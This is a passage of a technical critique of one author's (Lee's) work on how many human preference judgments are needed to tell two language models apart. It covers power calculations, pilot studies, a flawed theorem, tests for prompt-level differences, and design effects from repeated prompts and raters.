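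*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) notes that once the results are in, comparing the observed margin with the minimum detectable margin only restates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference. For preference judgments, an observed margin equal to the minimum at 90% power corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. A team that dismisses every smaller margin is in effect running a test at the 0.1% level.

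### Detectability curves

The minimum detectable margin applies to a single number of judgments. A detectability curve plots the probability of detecting a difference against the number of judgments. Lee estimates these curves from existing data. For a given pair of models and a given n, a program samples n recorded judgments with replacement and tests the result for significance. It repeats this many times, and the share of significant results is the estimated power at n. Sampling with replacement allows n to exceed the number of judgments collected.

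When the judgments are independent, the simulation is unnecessary. If B won 56% of the judgments on record, each draw favors B with probability 0.56, so the curve is the power of the exact test at p = 0.56 plus simulation noise. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

The main weakness of this method is that it treats the observed margin as the true one. For the 56–44 result, the curve reaches 90% at around 730 judgments, but a 95% confidence interval for the true margin runs from about −0.04 to 0.16. A little over 100 judgments would be enough if the true margin were 0.16, while no number would be enough if it were zero.

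The method is most misleading when the two models are identical. Their true detectability curve is flat, because the chance of finding a difference never exceeds the test's false-alarm rate, however many judgments the team collects. But 100 judgments between identical models split exactly 50–50 only 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the resampled curve rises towards 100%, which makes it seem that a large enough study would find a difference. The curve shows how many judgments would be enough if the observed margin were correct, but it adds no evidence that the margin is correct.

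Lee also writes that "detectability saturates" when the margin is small. If this means that power levels off below 100%, it is wrong. For a two-sided 5% test, power is approximately the area under the standard normal curve to the left of

2|δ|√n − 1.96.

For any margin other than zero, power approaches 100% as the number of judgments grows. At a margin of 0.02, power is about 24% with 1,000 judgments, 52% with 2,500, 81% with 5,000 and 98% with 10,000.

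The power curve has the same shape for small margins as for large ones. Power depends on the margin δ and the number of judgments n only through δ√n, so the curve for a margin of 0.02 is the curve for 0.20 stretched a hundredfold along the n axis. 10,000 judgments at the smaller margin therefore give about the same power as 100 at the larger. Over the first 500 judgments, the stretched curve looks almost flat because they cover only its very beginning.

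Lee is right about diminishing returns in the sense that the minimum detectable margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgments. The first 1,000 judgments bring it down to 0.051, and the next 1,000 bring it down only to 0.036. A ceiling on power must have some other cause. For example, thousands of votes may cover the same few prompts, and those votes are not independent evidence about prompts in general.

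## Choosing the margin to plan for

The formula for the number of judgments, 2.63/δ² for a two-sided 5% test with 90% power, requires a value for δ, the margin the team is trying to measure. A team that plans for a margin of 0.10 collects 263 judgments. If the true margin is 0.05, the study has only about a 37% chance of detecting it, instead of the planned 90%.

A team can plan for the smallest margin that would change its decision, or it can guess the true margin from similar comparisons or a pilot study. The first approach is usually better, because the guesses tend to be poor.

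### The smallest difference that matters

Suppose a firm uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and is considering a switch to Gemini 4 Carbon. On the text leaderboard that Arena published on 22 November, Flash has 1,498 points and a median cost of 1 cent per task, while Carbon has 1,527 points and costs 5 cents. The switch would therefore cost an extra $4 per 100 tasks. At a margin of δ, Carbon wins 200δ more judgments than it loses in every 100, ignoring ties. If the firm would pay 50 cents for each net win, it needs 8 net wins per 100 tasks to break even. That is a margin of 0.04, and telling the models apart at that margin takes about 1,640 judgments. If the firm would pay only 20 cents, the break-even margin is 0.10 and 263 judgments are enough.

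The firm can do this without guessing the true margin. If the true margin is below 0.04, the firm should keep Flash anyway, so it loses nothing if the study fails to detect the difference. The two models' ratings imply a margin of about 0.042. At 50 cents per win, that would make the two choices almost equally good, so a wrong decision would cost very little.

It's hard to decide how much a win is worth. A team that can't do so can still consider what it would do if the margin were 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10, and calculate how many judgments it would need to detect each. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend computing power for a range of possible effects because the true effect is the hardest input to estimate. It's better to do this before paying for any judgments, since the team may find that it can't afford the study. Detecting a margin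 of 0.01, for example, takes more than 26,000 judgments.

### Margins in earlier comparisons

Lee measured margins in human judgments from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write the prompts, and MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts. Lee kept the 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments, and 15 MT-Bench pairs. The table gives the size of the margin regardless of which model won, a 95% bootstrap interval (from resampling the pairs), and the number of judgments needed for 90% power.

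| | Arena margin | Interval | Judgments | MT-Bench margin | Interval | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 0.057–0.186 | 395 | 0.047 | 0.007–0.230 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 0.088–0.264 | 73 | 0.187 | 0.037–0.285 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 0.216–0.371 | 26 | 0.285 | 0.181–0.403 | 32 |

Half of these comparisons would need only about 30 judgments. Only a minority have margins so small that they take far more judgments than people usually collect, although Lee writes in the summary that most do. Lee calls a pair a near-tie if its margin is 0.10 or less, which includes 6 of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) and 3 of the 15 MT-Bench pairs (20%). The median margin among the near-ties is 0.072 on Arena and 0.037 on MT-Bench, which would take about 506 and 1,878 judgments.

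These figures are very uncertain because there are so few pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the share of near-ties could be anywhere from about 7% to 35% on Arena and from 4% to 48% on MT-Bench. They aren't independent, because the same models appear in several pairs. The interval for MT-Bench's 10th percentile corresponds to anything from 50 judgments to more than 53,000. Lee also gives two values for Arena's 10th percentile, 0.082 in the main results and 0.133 in an appendix on ties, although both leave ties out. The smaller value requires more than twice as many judgments.

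The 34 pairs aren't a random sample of comparisons either. Arena's visitors don't choose which models they see, which counts against Lee's suggestion that pairs with a clear winner attract more votes. Under its policy, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), the site usually gives every public model the same chance of selection but raises it for new and leading models. Whatever the reason some pairs received 200 votes, their margins are a poor guide for a team comparing two strong models today.

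The current leaderboard is a better guide. In Arena's version without ties, the top 20 models are within 49 points of one another. The median gap among their 190 pairs is 12.5 points, a margin of about 0.018, which would take about 8,100 judgments to detect. Lee's median Arena pair takes 26, but its margin is 0.321, equivalent to about 265 points, the gap between first place and 249th. All 1,176 pairs among the top 49 models would count as near-ties by Lee's definition.

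Successive versions of one model can be even closer. On the 22 November leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 1,504 points, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both have 1,502. Confirming a two-point gap would take about 317,000 judgments.

These margins are approximate because they come from ratings, which Arena can also adjust for answer length and formatting, but the leaders are still close. Arena publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. On the leaderboard without ties, the tenth-placed model's spread runs from 4th to 20th, even with almost 47,000 votes.

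Lee also looked at images and code. Pick-a-Pic is a collection of human choices between images that two models generated from the same prompt. Of its 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models, 710 (14.2%) had margins of 0.10 or less. On BigCodeArena, where judges can run the code that the models write, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins that small. The median margins among these near-ties were 0.045 and 0.049, respectively. Lee estimates that they require about 1,600 and 1,364 judgments, but the formula gives about 1,300 and 1,100.

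The shares are unreliable because Lee included any comparison with at least 10 decisive judgments. With exactly 10, a near-tie means each model won at least four. Two equally good models would fall outside that range 34% of the time, and a pair with a true margin of 0.20 would fall inside it 34% of the time. Pick-a-Pic's margins are also for single prompts, while those from Arena and BigCodeArena are averages over many prompts. So the figures don't establish that code is harder to compare than chat, or that images are easier.

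Published margins also tend to be too large if researchers mostly publish significant results. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. In a study of 25 people, a two-sided test has only about 30% power, and the system needs at least 18 wins, or 72%, to reach significance, so every significant result in its favour exaggerates its lead. A team that planned its study around a published 72% would collect 55 judgments when it needed 117.

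### Whether curated prompts widen the margin

Lee suggests that teams switch to a curated set if they can't collect enough judgments on open-ended prompts. Lee argues, on weak evidence, that MT-Bench produces larger margins than Arena because curation reduces the variance between prompts by a factor of 1.5.

All three percentiles of the margin in the table are slightly lower on MT-Bench than on Arena, though the intervals are too wide for that to mean much. In another of Lee's comparisons, which uses random subsamples of 50 judgments, the median result corresponds to a larger margin on MT-Bench (0.34) than on Arena (0.24). But this comparison seems to involve different Arena pairs from the table. Lee reports 3,000 subsamples for MT-Bench and 29,200 for Arena, which means 15 MT-Bench pairs and 146 Arena pairs if every pair contributed equally. Only 34 Arena pairs had the 200 judgments that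 the table requires.

For each pair of models that appears in both collections, Lee calculated the win rate on every prompt and then the variance of those win rates. The median variance was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and the median ratio between a pair's two variances was 1.49.

However, over 99.9% of the Arena prompts have only one judgment for a given pair. A win rate from one judgment is either 0 or 1, and the variance of a set of zeros and ones is p(1 − p), where p is the overall win rate, regardless of how the prompts differ. The Arena figure of 0.102 is therefore just the variance at an overall win rate of 0.885.

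MT-Bench has several judgments per prompt, and averaging them lowers the variance. If B had exactly a 70% chance of winning on every prompt, the variance of the per-prompt win rates would be 0.21 with one judgment per prompt, 0.105 with two and 0.042 with five. A ratio of 1.5 could easily arise this way with no difference between the prompts.

Lee also reports the variance within prompts, which is 0.015 on MT-Bench and 0 on Arena, where each prompt has only one judgment. Adding the two kinds of variance gives 0.102 for Arena and about 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of 1.26. At face value, that would raise the margin from about 0.385 to 0.41 and reduce the number of judgments needed by about an eighth. Even this small gain might come from the judges, since the two collections used different people.

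Lower variance between prompts wouldn't help by itself, because only the overall win rate matters when each judgment uses a fresh prompt. Curation could increase the margin if curators picked tasks on which the models differ, but the result would then be the win rate on those tasks. That may be what a team wants while developing a model, but not what it needs to know if its users write their own prompts.

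### Pilot studies

Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, B wins 56% of 50 judgments, so the observed margin is 0.06 and the formula gives 731 judgments for the main study.

Like a detectability curve, this calculation treats the observed margin as the true one. The 95% interval for the margin runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, so the main study could need as few as 66 judgments or an unlimited number. A single vote also makes a large difference. B won 28 of the 50, but the formula would have given 1,642 judgments with 27 wins and 411 with 29.

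If the true margin is 0.06, B wins 30 or more judgments in about a third of 50-judgment pilots. After such a pilot, the team plans a main study of at most 263 judgments, which has no better than an even chance of detecting the difference. In another 24% of pilots, B ties with A or falls behind.

A larger pilot doesn't help much. If the true margin is 0.06, even the full study of 731 judgments measures it only to within about 0.036 either way. Measuring it to within a quarter of its value would take more than 4,000 judgments, nearly six times as many as the study the pilot was meant to plan.

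Lee does have evidence that early results resemble later ones. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 judgments, the margin over the first 50 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margin, which supports the assumption that win rates stay fairly constant. But many of these pairs had large margins, and 50 judgments are easily enough to distinguish a margin of 0.35 from one of 0.10. The correlation would be high even if pilots of that size were useless for distinguishing 0.06 from 0.02, which a team needs to do when its models are close.

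A team may also give up too soon. If the pilot's margin is below about 0.05, Lee advises the team to consider curated prompts or to report the comparison as underpowered. But when the true margin is 0.10, more than a fifth of 50-judgment pilots give a margin that small, even though 263 judgments would have been enough to tell the models apart.

Pilots are more useful for finding large differences. If B wins 40 of 50, the margin is probably between 0.19 and 0.41, and the team hardly needs a main study. A pilot can also reveal practical problems, such as confusing instructions or many ties. For a close comparison, the team should size the main study for the smallest margin that matters to it, whatever the pilot's win rate.

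### Earlier studies of underpowered evaluation

Well before Lee's paper, researchers were finding that evaluations of language systems were too small. Card and colleagues surveyed the human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing, and found 117 comparisons of a new model with a baseline in 41 papers. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. The raters scored items on a scale rather than choosing between two answers.

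Card and colleagues estimated how much ratings vary between people and between items in several large data sets, then simulated experiments to find the power of such designs. With the variation typical of most of those data sets, experiments with 100 items and three raters had less than 80% power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items took 10 or more ratings per item.

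They found the same problem in automatic tests. They estimated that MRPC, a 1,725-item test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, could reliably detect only accuracy improvements of 1.62 percentage points or more. Papers that reported a new best result on MRPC had improved accuracy by an average of 0.63 points.

*How Many Raters Do You Need?* (Homan, Wein and colleagues, 2023) simulated comparisons between two hypothetical models, varying both the models' answers and the human ratings. Once the models were similar enough, a reliable comparison took more raters than researchers usually recruit. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) fitted the simulation to real ratings, including a set of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. For many measures of performance, even 5 to 10 responses per item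 were too few. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item on fewer items was sometimes better.

That advice doesn't carry over directly to preference judgments. The simulated models had to match human ratings item by item, so it mattered how people would rate each one. A win rate is an average over prompts, so a team can estimate it without knowing the result on any particular prompt. Later work on how to divide a rating budget makes a similar distinction. The Decoder reports that about 1,000 annotations can be enough with the right split, and that evaluations using the majority vote need many examples with few raters, while those measuring the range of opinion need fewer examples with many raters.

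Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* They asked people to rank three models' summaries of 100 news articles from each of three sources, then drew 1,000 smaller samples from each set of 100. They report that no sample of 50 articles reversed the overall preference, and concluded that 50 are enough to tell which of two models people prefer.

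For large margins they are right. On one source, GPT-4 beat each of the other two models 79% of the time, and the formula gives only 32 judgments for a margin that wide. But on the same source, StableLM beat FlanT5 by only 54% to 46%, which would take 1,642 judgments to confirm. It is also hard to see how no sample reversed that result, because if 100 judgments split 54 to 46, a random half of them puts the losing model ahead about one time in six. Like Lee's detectability curves, the method treats the result in the full set as the truth, so it couldn't have detected an error in that result.

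Shaib and colleagues also found that people's preferences depended on the question they were asked. When people were asked to choose as if they were monitoring the news for important world events, StableLM's share against FlanT5 fell from 54% to 47%. The models, articles and summaries were the same, so a margin from an earlier study may not apply even to the same two models if judges in the new study are asked a different question.

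## When the margin varies between prompts and raters

So far, we have assumed that each comparison has a single margin. But a win rate of 0.55 could mean that B is slightly better at every task, or that it is much better at some, such as coding, and worse at others, such as writing letters.

A team can therefore ask whether judges prefer B on average, or whether the models differ on any prompt. The average is enough if the team has to pick one model for everyone. If it could send coding questions to one model and letters to the other, it would also want to know about differences that cancel out in the average. The two questions require different numbers of judgments, and using the wrong formula can make a study a tenth of the size it needs to be.

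### Average margins and squared margins

Let δ_i be the margin on prompt i, and let E denote the average over all prompts. If half the prompts ask for code, where B's margin is +0.20, and half ask for letters, where it is −0.10, the average margin E(δ_i) is 0.05.

If the team collects one judgment on each randomly drawn prompt, B wins with probability ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.55. As before, each judgment provides about 2(E δ_i)² = 0.005 nats, and a two-sided 5% test with 90% power needs 1,051 judgments.

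Working out the information on each prompt first and then averaging makes the planned sample too small. It gives 2E(δ_i²) = 0.05 nats per judgment, ten times the correct figure, and suggests that about 105 judgments are enough. A study of that size would have less than a 20% chance of detecting B's lead.

The two figures differ because of the variance between prompts:

E(δ_i²) = (E δ_i)² + Var(δ_i), or 0.025 = 0.0025 + 0.0225.

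Nine-tenths of the squared-margin figure comes from the models having different strengths, which doesn't show which one judges prefer overall. If the margins were +0.15 and −0.15, judges would have no overall preference, but the squared-margin formula would still give 117 judgments as enough to detect one.

The larger figure would be right for a team that already knew the margins, but that team wouldn't need the study. It could count a win for B on a coding prompt and a win for A on a letter as evidence for the same pattern, and a one-sided test would need about 86 judgments to confirm that pattern with 90% power.

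### Where the theory of accumulated information goes wrong

In Lee's theory, each judgment has its own margin, between −1/4 and 1/4, so the accumulated information K depends on the squared margins. The null hypothesis is that every margin is zero, and the alternative is any set of margins that makes K large enough. Lee states three results:

- Theorem 3.2: for any test, the false-alarm rate plus the worst-case miss probability is at least ½e^(−K).
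- Theorem 3.3: there are constants c and C, and a test for each K, such that the same sum is at most e^(−cK) for all sets of margins with at least CK nats of information.
- Proposition 3.4: if n margins come at random from some distribution, the average accumulated information is proportional to nE(δ²), and the test from Theorem 3.3 works once nE(δ²) is large enough.

Lee concludes that accumulated information is necessary and sufficient for detecting a difference, up to constants. The necessity claim is correct because it follows from applying the Bretagnolle–Huber bound to one set of margins at a time.

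Lee's proof does not establish the sufficient part. Its test declares a difference when the score L is at least K/2. If there is no difference, e^L has a mean of 1, so by Markov's inequality L reaches K/2 with probability at most e^(−K/2). If there is a difference, L has a mean of at least CK and rarely falls below half its mean. Both steps are valid, but L is the log-likelihood ratio for the true margins, so calculating it requires knowing them. The proof therefore constructs a different test for each set of margins, but the theorem requires a single test that works for all of them.

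Proposition 3.4 has the same flaw. If the margins are random and each prompt gets one judgment, the results are distributed like tosses of a coin whose bias is the average margin. The information is then about 2n(E δ)², however much the margins vary.

The proposition also conflicts with Lee's claim that curated prompts provide more information because they vary less. For a fixed average margin, less variation in the margin makes E(δ²) smaller, so the proposition implies that curated prompts provide less information. None of this affects the planning formula 2.63/δ², because its δ is the average margin.

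### Random signs

A short argument shows that no other test could rescue Theorem 3.3. Suppose the margin has the same size d on every prompt, but a separate fair coin toss decides which model each prompt favours. On a fresh prompt, B wins with probability

½(½ + d) + ½(½ − d) = ½.

The results are also independent, so every sequence of n results has probability 1/2ⁿ, as if the models were identical. A test with a false-alarm rate of α therefore declares a difference with probability α in this case too, and its miss probability, averaged over all the patterns of signs, is 1 − α. For at least one pattern, the miss probability is at least 1 − α, so the two worst-case errors add up to at least 1, which is no better than a test that ignores the data.

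K can be arbitrarily large. With d = 1/4, each judgment provides 0.131 nats by Lee's accounting, so 10,000 judgments provide about 1,308 nats. Theorem 3.3 implies that the errors shrink towards zero as K grows, but they don't shrink, so the theorem is false as stated. The same argument works even for d = 1/2, where the same model always wins on a given prompt.

Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin proved this result before preference leaderboards existed, in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013), while studying whether rare genetic variants affect the risk of disease. In one data set they describe, about half of the 93 variants appeared in only one person. A variant with one carrier is like a prompt with one judgment, because that person either has the disease or doesn't. If such variants can either raise or lower the risk, every test is powerless, however strong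 the effects are.

The problem becomes solvable if all the effects go in the same direction, because the total number of wins is then a good test as long as enough prompts show a difference. Mukherjee and colleagues put the minimum at about the square root of the number of prompts, or about 100 for 10,000 prompts. If B always wins on only 50 of those prompts and the models are equal on the rest, B's expected total is 5,025 wins, half a standard deviation above 5,000.

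*Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (Aliakbarpour and Silwal, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for data with more than two possible outcomes. It considers taking about one observation from each of many sources and testing whether the sources all follow a given distribution or all differ from it. Without some agreement among the sources, the observations can look the same in both cases. If every source deviates in the same direction on each outcome, the test needs no more data than with a single source. For preference judgments, this condition would mean that no prompt favours A if any prompt favours B. That might be true of a large model and a much weaker one, but it's a poor assumption for two strong models from different developers.

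### What a second judgment reveals

The random-sign argument fails as soon as each prompt has two judgments. If one judge prefers B on a prompt with a margin of δ_i, a second judge is more likely to do so as well. The probability that they agree is

(½ + δ_i)² + (½ − δ_i)² = ½ + 2δ_i².

Averaged over prompts, the agreement rate is ½ + 2E(δ_i²), or 0.55 in the example with code and letters. Because δ_i is squared, prompts that favour A no longer cancel out prompts that favour B.

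The team can check whether the models differ on any prompt by counting the prompts on which the two judges agree and testing whether they exceed half. The test is one-sided because independent judges can't agree less than half the time on average. Detecting a 55% agreement rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power takes 2.14/0.05², or about 856 prompts and 1,712 judgments. The test works just as well when the overall win rate is exactly 50%, for example when B wins about 66% of the time on half the prompts and 34% on the other half.

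Halving every prompt's margin cuts the excess agreement to a quarter, so the test needs 16 times as many prompts. A test of the average margin would need only four times as many.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use the same idea in *Learning Populations of Parameters* to study large collections of coins with unknown biases. If two flips of each coin give two heads, two tails and one of each in the proportions 1:1:2, nearly all the coins must be close to fair. They also show that t flips per coin reveal only the first t moments of the biases (the average, the average square, and so on). One judgment per prompt can therefore reveal only the average margin, and two can also reveal the average squared margin.

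Two judgments per prompt aren't enough to show how the margin is distributed across prompts. Suppose the margin is 0.158 on every prompt, with half of the prompts favouring each model. Or suppose that 10% of prompts always produce the same winner, again split evenly between the models, and that each model is equally likely to win on the other 90%. The average squared margin is 0.025 in both cases, so pairs of judgments have the same distribution. A team deciding whether to route some prompts to another model would need more judgments per prompt to tell which case it is in.

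Squaring the observed margin on each prompt gives a biased estimate of the squared true margin. With one judgment per prompt, the square is always 0.25, even if the models are identical. Tian and colleagues avoid this bias by counting pairs of judgments on the same prompt. If B wins four of the five judgments on a prompt, B wins both judgments in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so the estimate of the squared win rate is 0.60, while squaring 0.8 would give 0.64.

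An agreement test can also mislead when votes agree for reasons other than a difference between the models. If one judge votes twice, the votes may agree because the judge has a consistent taste that nobody else shares. If two judges see the same pair of answers, they will tend to agree whenever one answer is clearly better, which is often the case even when both come from copies of one model. To measure a difference between models, the team needs fresh answers from both models for each judgment.

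Published agreement rates usually come from judges who saw the same answers. In *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on models that can discuss images, three experts labeled 100 comparisons and agreed with one another 77% of the time, excluding ties. That implies an average squared margin of 0.135 and a typical margin of about 0.37. This margin is for a particular pair of answers, so it includes luck in what each model wrote. It also covers many pairs of models, some probably far apart in quality. For both reasons, it is best read as an upper limit on how much the margin between two models varies from prompt to prompt.

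### Why the evidence has to grow with the number of prompts

With more than two judgments per prompt, the natural generalisation of counting agreements is a chi-square statistic. Mukherjee and colleagues use it in this form, where r is the number of judgments per prompt and W_i is the number that B wins:

T = Σ 4(W_i − r/2)²/r.

With one judgment per prompt (r = 1), every term equals 1 whichever model wins, so T equals the number of prompts. With more judgments, each term has a mean of 1 + 4(r − 1)δ_i², so prompts on which the models differ tend to raise T. If the models are identical, each term has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2/r).

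Over m prompts, the random variation in T is therefore proportional to √m, and the combined effect of the margins has to exceed it. With two judgments per prompt and the usual error rates, the accumulated information must reach about 2.9√m nats, which is 86 nats for 856 prompts and 293 for 10,000. A team that knew the margins in advance would need only 4.28 nats for any number of prompts. The requirement is higher otherwise because the team doesn't know which model each prompt favours.

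The same square root appears throughout the theory of testing many quantities at once, much of which goes back to Yuri Ingster's work on detecting signals in Gaussian noise. Suppose each round of data consists of one toss of each of m coins. Telling whether the coins are all fair or at least a distance ε from fair takes on the order of √m/ε² rounds, while estimating all the biases takes about m/ε². Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) studied a more general version of this problem in *Testing Bayesian Networks*. *Testing Product Distributions* (2020) describes the √m/ε² rate as necessary and sufficient for independent coins.

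Chhor and Carpentier (2020), in *Sharp Local Minimax Rates for Goodness-of-Fit Testing*, measure the distance by the sum of squared margins. For fair coins, they find that the smallest detectable sum is of order √m/r. Multiplying by r gives accumulated information of order √m, consistent with the calculation above. They assume an even number of rounds, so each prompt gets at least two judgments. With only one judgment per prompt, the formula would wrongly imply that a large study could detect large margins of unknown sign.

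Gaussian data don't have this restriction, because a single measurement can be surprisingly large in either direction. If judges rated how strongly they preferred an answer, and the team knew how much such ratings vary when the models are equal, one rating per prompt could reveal differences even if the team didn't know which model each prompt favored. A vote for A or B doesn't record the strength of the preference, so the team needs repeated votes on each prompt to get the same information.

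When only a few prompts show a difference, two judgments each aren't enough either. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that if fewer than about √m prompts differ, every test is powerless unless r is at least of the order of log m. Suppose the same model always wins on 20 of 10,000 prompts and the models are equal on the rest. With five judgments per prompt, about 625 prompts would have unanimous votes by chance, give or take 24, and the 20 real differences would add only about 19 to that count. With 15 judgments per prompt, chance would produce fewer than one unanimous prompt on average, so the 20 prompts with real differences would be easy to see.

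### Repeated judgments and the average margin

Repeating prompts helps reveal differences between prompts, but it is an inefficient way to measure the average margin, because a second judgment on a coding prompt partly repeats the first one's evidence that B is good at code.

The usual measure of this overlap is the intraclass correlation ρ, the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. A cluster here is all the judgments on one prompt. In the example, the variance between prompts is 0.0225 and the total variance of a judgment is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so ρ is about 0.09. If each prompt has r judgments, the variance of the observed win rate is larger than it would be with independent judgments by a factor of

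1 + (r − 1)ρ.

The statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the width of a confidence interval is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, while the number of judgments needed is multiplied by the design effect itself. With five judgments per prompt, the design effect is 1.36, so the team needs about 1,430 judgments instead of 1,051.

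The table compares the two goals for the example with code and letters, at 90% power. The test of the average is two-sided and the test for differences is one-sided, both at the 5% significance level.

| Judgments per prompt | Total judgments to detect the average margin | Total judgments to detect differences on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,051 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 1,150 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 1,240 | 920 |
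| 5 | 1,430 | 530 |

A team that wants only the average should use each prompt once, if prompts are cheap. If good prompts are scarce, repeating them still helps, up to a point. When m prompts share the judgments equally, the total needed is

n = n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ/m),

where n₀ is the number needed with independent judgments. With 200 prompts, the team in the example needs about 1,830 judgments, or nine per prompt. With 95 prompts or fewer, the denominator is negative and no number of judgments is enough, because the sample may contain too many coding prompts by chance and more votes won't correct that.

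This assumes that the prompts are a sample of those the team cares about. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that variation between questions isn't a source of error for someone who cares only about a specific set of questions. If a firm wants to compare the models on exactly its 200 standard requests and judges each equally often, the only uncertainty is in the votes on each request, and about 955 judgments would be enough.

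Ignoring the design effect also produces false alarms. Suppose B's margin is +0.15 on half the prompts and −0.15 on the rest, so neither model is preferred on average. A 5% test that treats every vote as independent would still find an average preference about 9% of the time with five judgments per prompt, and 23% of the time with 20. A significant result would be good evidence that the models differ on some prompts, but the team would probably report it as a win for one of them.

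Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds, for every pair of results in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the overall average, divided by n². On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of one model's accuracy was 3.05 times the ordinary one. To reach a given precision, the test would therefore need about nine times as many questions as the ordinary formula implies. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

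A shared prompt makes some comparisons less precise, but not all. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, 2,400 responses to prompts asked 20 times each counted as only 407 independent responses when comparing one group of prompts with another. The study made no such correction when comparing models that had all answered the same prompts, because a prompt that raises or lowers every model's result cancels out. This also happens in a preference judgment, since both models answer the same prompt. But a prompt's effect doesn't cancel out if it suits one model better than the other, and the variance of δ_i measures this remaining effect.

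### How large the correlation is

The correlation depends on what the team repeats. If several judges compare the same two answers, their votes share both the prompt and the random variation in the answers. If neither model is preferred on average, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the 77% agreement in *VisionArena* would imply a ρ of 0.54. However large r is, r judgments are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. At that ρ, any number of experts judging one pair of answers would be worth less than two judgments on fresh prompts.

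Asking one language model to judge the same thing repeatedly can be even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from various models and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Fresh answers to the same prompt should be less correlated. Wang separated the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers, which corresponds to a ρ below 0.2. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on programming tasks, the ratio was about a sixth, or a ρ of about 0.03. These figures are for correctness rather than preferences,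 but they suggest that a team that has to reuse prompts should at least generate new answers each time.

Lee also examined correlation, but treated all the judgments in a study as one cluster (m = 1 in the formula above), which greatly exaggerates the effect of correlation. At a margin of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.001, Lee's table gives a requirement of more than 10,000 judgments, though under that calculation no number would actually be enough. With five judgments per prompt and the same ρ, the design effect is 1.004 and the requirement rises from 1,051 to 1,055. Even a ρ of 0.01 raises it only to 1,093.

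Lee calls the single cluster conservative, but it describes a study in which every vote comes from the same prompt or the same judge. Collecting more votes on one prompt can't show how the models compare on others, so the result is correct for that study, but it doesn't apply to one with hundreds of prompts.

### Clustering by rater

Judgments can also be correlated because they come from the same person. Suppose half of all raters choose B 62% of the time and the other half choose it 48% of the time, perhaps because B writes longer answers. The average is again 55%, and the correlation between two votes by one rater is about 0.02. Even this small correlation can matter, because a rater often judges many more prompts than a prompt has raters. If ten raters provide 100 judgments each, the design effect is about 3, and the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to fewer than 350 independent ones.

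The formula for a limited number of prompts also applies to raters. To detect a margin of 0.05 with this correlation, the team needs at least 21 raters, however many judgments each one makes. It needs about 3,360 judgments in total with 30 raters, and about 1,300 with 100. So recruiting more raters is often a better use of money than asking the existing ones for more judgments.

The number of conversations per rater varies widely between data sets. Chiang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 each. Anthropic HH, an earlier collection of human preferences, had 338,704 conversations from only 143 people, or about 2,370 each. Since Arena's votes were spread over 50 models, most visitors can't have judged the same pair more than once or twice.

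The design effect formula assumes clusters of equal size. The average size is a reasonable substitute only if the sizes don't differ too much, and a few very active raters can make it misleading. If 900 people vote once and one person votes 100 times, the average is 1.1 votes per person, but the variance depends on the average weighted by votes, which is 10.9. With a ρ of 0.02, the weighted average gives a design effect of 1.2, while the simple average gives 1.002.

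Lee tested whether correlated votes could explain why so many Arena comparisons are inconclusive. Standard errors clustered by prompt were almost identical to ordinary ones, with a median ratio of 1.000, so Lee concluded that small margins were to blame instead. But almost every Arena prompt has only one judgment for a given pair of models, so the two standard errors would have been almost equal even if votes on the same prompt were strongly correlated.

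The check also can't detect correlation within raters. If one person votes on 50 different prompts, clustering by prompt treats the votes as 50 independent observations. Detecting this correlation requires clustering by rater. It probably matters little for most pairs on Arena, where each rater casts few votes, but it could matter for a company that employs only a dozen annotators.

When both prompts and raters repeat, the two effects roughly add up. If each prompt has r judgments, each rater makes s of them and nobody judges the same prompt twice, the design effect is about

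1 + (r − 1)ρ_prompt + (s − 1)ρ_rater.

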